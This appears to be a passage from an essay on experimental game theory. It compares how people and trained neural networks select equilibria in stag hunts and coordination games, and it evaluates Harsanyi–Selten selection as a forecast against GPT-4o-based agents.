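Playing other games as well strongly affected people's choices. Dal Bó and colleagues gave new groups just one of the sixteen games. In this game, when one player chooses Stag and the other Hare, the first gets 20 and the second gets 65. Hare is risk dominant because a player loses 40 by deviating alone from the Hare equilibrium and only 25 by deviating alone from the Stag equilibrium. When this game was one of the sixteen, Stag's share fell from 47% to 20%. When it was the only game people played, the share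 rose with experience and reached a high level.

This may be partly because people carry a choice from one game to the next. In the first round, they chose Stag more often in a game if the neighbouring games on the screen were more favourable to Stag. The estimated effect was not statistically significant in the last round, but it had not clearly shrunk.

This resembles the second explanation for the networks' choices, in which similar games get similar play, so play switches from Stag to Hare where the risk-dominant equilibrium changes. Most of the sixteen games fit this account in the last round, when a majority chose Stag only where it was risk dominant. But the experiment did not test the mechanism, and other experiments with many similar games have had the opposite result.

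### A different stag hunt every round

Van Huyck, Battalio and Rankin (2000), in *Strategic similarity and emergent conventions*, gave people a long series of stag hunts that were similar but not identical. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017), in *Coordination and Transfer*, repeated the experiment with twelve groups of eight people. Each group played 75 rounds.

In each round, a stag was worth 370 to each player if both hunted it and nothing to a player who hunted it alone, while a hare was worth a random amount between 1 and 369. The computer added a small random bonus to every payoff and shuffled the order of the actions. Players could not repeat "the first action" from the previous round, so a group needed a more general rule to coordinate. One such rule would have been risk dominance, under which players hunt stag when a hare is worth less than 185 and hare when it is worth more.

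No group settled on that rule. Cooper and Van Huyck count a group as having a convention if at least 80% of its choices in the last 15 rounds fit the same principle. By this measure, eight of the twelve groups settled on payoff dominance, and a ninth narrowly missed the cutoff. In four of the eight, every player hunted stag in all of the last 15 rounds, including those where a hare was worth more than 185. This agrees with the original result, in which any convention that emerged was payoff dominant.

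This result does not contradict the global-games theorem of van Damme and Carlsson. Their argument starts from games where one action is dominant, and this series contained none, because a hare was always worth more than nothing and less than a shared stag. The theorem also assumes that players observe the payoffs with some noise, but these players saw them exactly.

Repeated meetings could have helped, since each pair met about eleven times over the 75 rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues found that people chose Stag more often in experiments where the same pairs met more often, at least in games with a threshold of 4/5. But Battalio and colleagues also used groups of eight and 75 rounds, and their groups often moved towards Hare. It probably mattered more that the changing series included many games in which Stag was the safer choice. A group could coordinate on Stag in those games and then keep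 choosing it in the harder ones.

Cooper and Van Huyck found signs that the players had learned a general principle. After the stag hunts, each group of eight played games in which everyone picked a number from 1 to 7. A player did best by matching the number at a given rank among the other seven, such as the second lowest, and everyone did best if all chose 7. These groups chose higher numbers than groups that had not played stag hunts, especially if they had settled on Stag. Their first choices in the stag hunts predicted little of their later play, so the difference came mainly from what they had learned together.

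This principle has limits. In an early trial, two groups that had settled on Stag then played a game in which payoffs depended on the lowest number anyone chose, and they quickly moved to the safe equilibrium. Even if each of seven other players independently aims for the best equilibrium with probability 0.8, all seven do so only 21% of the time.

### Adding a third action

People respond to dominated actions much more than the networks do. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1990), Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross added a dominated third action to games with two pure equilibria. Changing the payoffs from playing against that action could change which equilibrium people played.

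The following stag hunt, which is not one of theirs, illustrates why. The game is symmetric, so the table lists only the row player's payoffs. The two versions differ in the last column.

| | Stag | Hare | Share, version 1 | Share, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **Share** | 2 | −1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Share is always worse than Hare in version 1 and always worse than Stag in version 2, so it belongs to no equilibrium. But two players who both choose it get 4.5 each, more than at either equilibrium, so some people may choose it. Even a small chance of that can change the other player's best reply. Suppose a player thinks the other will choose Share with probability 0.2 and is otherwise equally likely to choose Stag or Hare. The best reply is then Hare in version 1, with an expected payoff of 3.4 against 1.6 for Stag, and Stag in version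 2, with 2.6 against 2.4 for Hare.

Tracing from the uniform prior also selects Hare in version 1 and Stag in version 2, but the uniform prior is not a good general model of people's starting beliefs. Dal Bó and colleagues extended two of their stag hunts to five actions by adding three between Hare and Stag, each with its own equilibrium. In both games, one of the middle actions is the best reply to an opponent who picks all five actions equally often. Tracing from the uniform prior would therefore start at a middle equilibrium and stay there.

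Only a minority of people ever chose a middle action, and the balance between Stag and Hare was similar to that in the two-action games. Stag and Hare probably stood out because they were at the corners of the table and had the highest and lowest equilibrium payoffs. People appear to have ruled out most of the table before comparing payoffs.

In *Deductive versus Inductive Equilibrium Selection* (2004), Ernan Haruvy and Dale Stahl had people play symmetric 3x3 games with several equilibria and compared two ways of predicting where play would end. The first applied a criterion such as payoff dominance or risk dominance to the payoff table. The second, which predicted better, applied a learning rule to the choices people made in the first round.

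In Young's 3x3 game, first-round choices can determine which equilibrium players reach. Suppose 5% of a group start with action 1, 30% with action 2 and 65% with action 3. Action 3 earns 6.7 on average and action 2 earns 5.6, so players who best-reply to the first round move to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, (3, 3). If instead 20% start with action 1, 30% with action 2 and 50% with action 3, action 2 earns 5.6 and action 3 earns 5.5. Best-replying players now move to (2, 2), although action 3 was the most popular choice in both groups. A criterion that uses only the payoff table must give the same prediction for both groups.

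### Programs written by students

In *How to Play (3x3)-Games* (2003), Reinhard Selten, Klaus Abbink, Joachim Buchta and Abdolkarim Sadrieh asked students to write computer programs that could play any 3x3 game. The programs competed on randomly generated games, and the students revised them between contests. These programs are more like the networks than people in ordinary laboratory experiments are, because each program must give an answer for every payoff table and do well against other programs with the same task.

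Where a game had several pure equilibria, the students' programs favoured the utilitarian one, which has the highest sum of payoffs. The theory Selten developed with Harsanyi would often select a different equilibrium. The students' choice makes sense as a convention because the sum is easy to compute and both players get the same answer, but it requires their payoffs to be in comparable units. Lensberg and Schenk-Hoppé multiplied each player's payoffs by a random factor, which made them incomparable, so their evolved programs could not have settled on the same convention.

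The students' programs and the networks faced almost the same problem but usually solved it differently. When linear tracing and the utilitarian criterion select different equilibria, the 3x3 networks choose the utilitarian one in only about a quarter of games.

### Harsanyi and Selten's theory as a forecast

Manning and Horton tested a modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's procedure on many more games, though most of these had far more than three actions. Each participant picked a number from a range of at least six whole numbers. In most games, that number determined part of the payoff, and there was a bonus if the two players' numbers met some condition, such as being equal. After exclusions, 4,249 people played 1,490 different games, about three people per game. Each person played once, without feedback.

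Manning and Horton turned the selected equilibrium into a forecast by assuming that people follow it 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. They compared this forecast with AI agents based on the language model GPT-4o, whose instructions described different depths of strategic reasoning. On average, the agents assigned 1.38 times as much probability to the choices people made as the equilibrium forecast did.

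The same agents beat a uniform guess by a factor of only 1.22. The ratio of the two factors shows that the uniform guess did about 13% better than the selected equilibria. Those equilibria did slightly better than a standard model in which people reason a few steps ahead from random play.

This is a poor result for the theory, but the scoring rule penalizes confident forecasts heavily. About 59% of the selected equilibria are pure. In a game with ten actions, a pure forecast gives probability 0.82 to one action and 0.02 to each of the others, while the uniform guess gives 0.1 to each action. The pure forecast scores better only if more than about 43% of people choose the predicted action. A pure equilibrium could therefore predict the most common choice and still score worse than the uniform guess.

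The score also depends on both whether people play an equilibrium and which one they play. Of the 1,487 games for which the procedure gave a result, 467 had only one symmetric equilibrium, so any error in those games comes from people not playing an equilibrium. Scoring the other games separately, using each game's other equilibria as alternative forecasts, would show how well the procedure selects.

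### Why do people and networks differ?

Much of the difference between people and networks may come from where they start. Untrained networks play close to 50-50, while people arrive with expectations about what others will do. In Cooper and Van Huyck's stag hunts, players hunted stag about 85% of the time in the first 15 rounds. If that rate was the same for every value of a hare, Stag was the best reply whenever a hare was worth less than about 315, which covers 85% of the possible values. Against a 50-50 opponent, Stag is the best reply only when a hare is worth less than 185, the same value at which the risk-dominant equilibrium changes. Best-replying could therefore lead people to the payoff-dominant equilibrium and networks to the risk-dominant one.

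First choices also matter more for people, who have little time to move away from them. The laboratory groups played between 8 and 75 rounds, while Condorelli and Furlan's program adjusted each network's weights more than eight million times. The sixteen-game experiment shows that people can still be moving towards risk dominance when a session ends, although the groups in the changing series were moving away from it.

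Another difference is that Van Huyck and colleagues' players saw only stag hunts, in which both players always prefer the same equilibrium, while the networks trained on all kinds of 2x2 games, including many with a conflict of interest. Spiliopoulos's networks became much more likely to choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt after training on games without conflict, so a person who had just played thousands of random 2x2 games might also choose stag less often.

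These 2x2 experiments also leave the product rule largely untested. All the stag hunts are symmetric, so they can't distinguish the product rule from the simpler 50-50 test. The networks nearly always choose the risk-dominant equilibrium when the two players prefer different equilibria, but the stag hunts can't show whether people would do the same.
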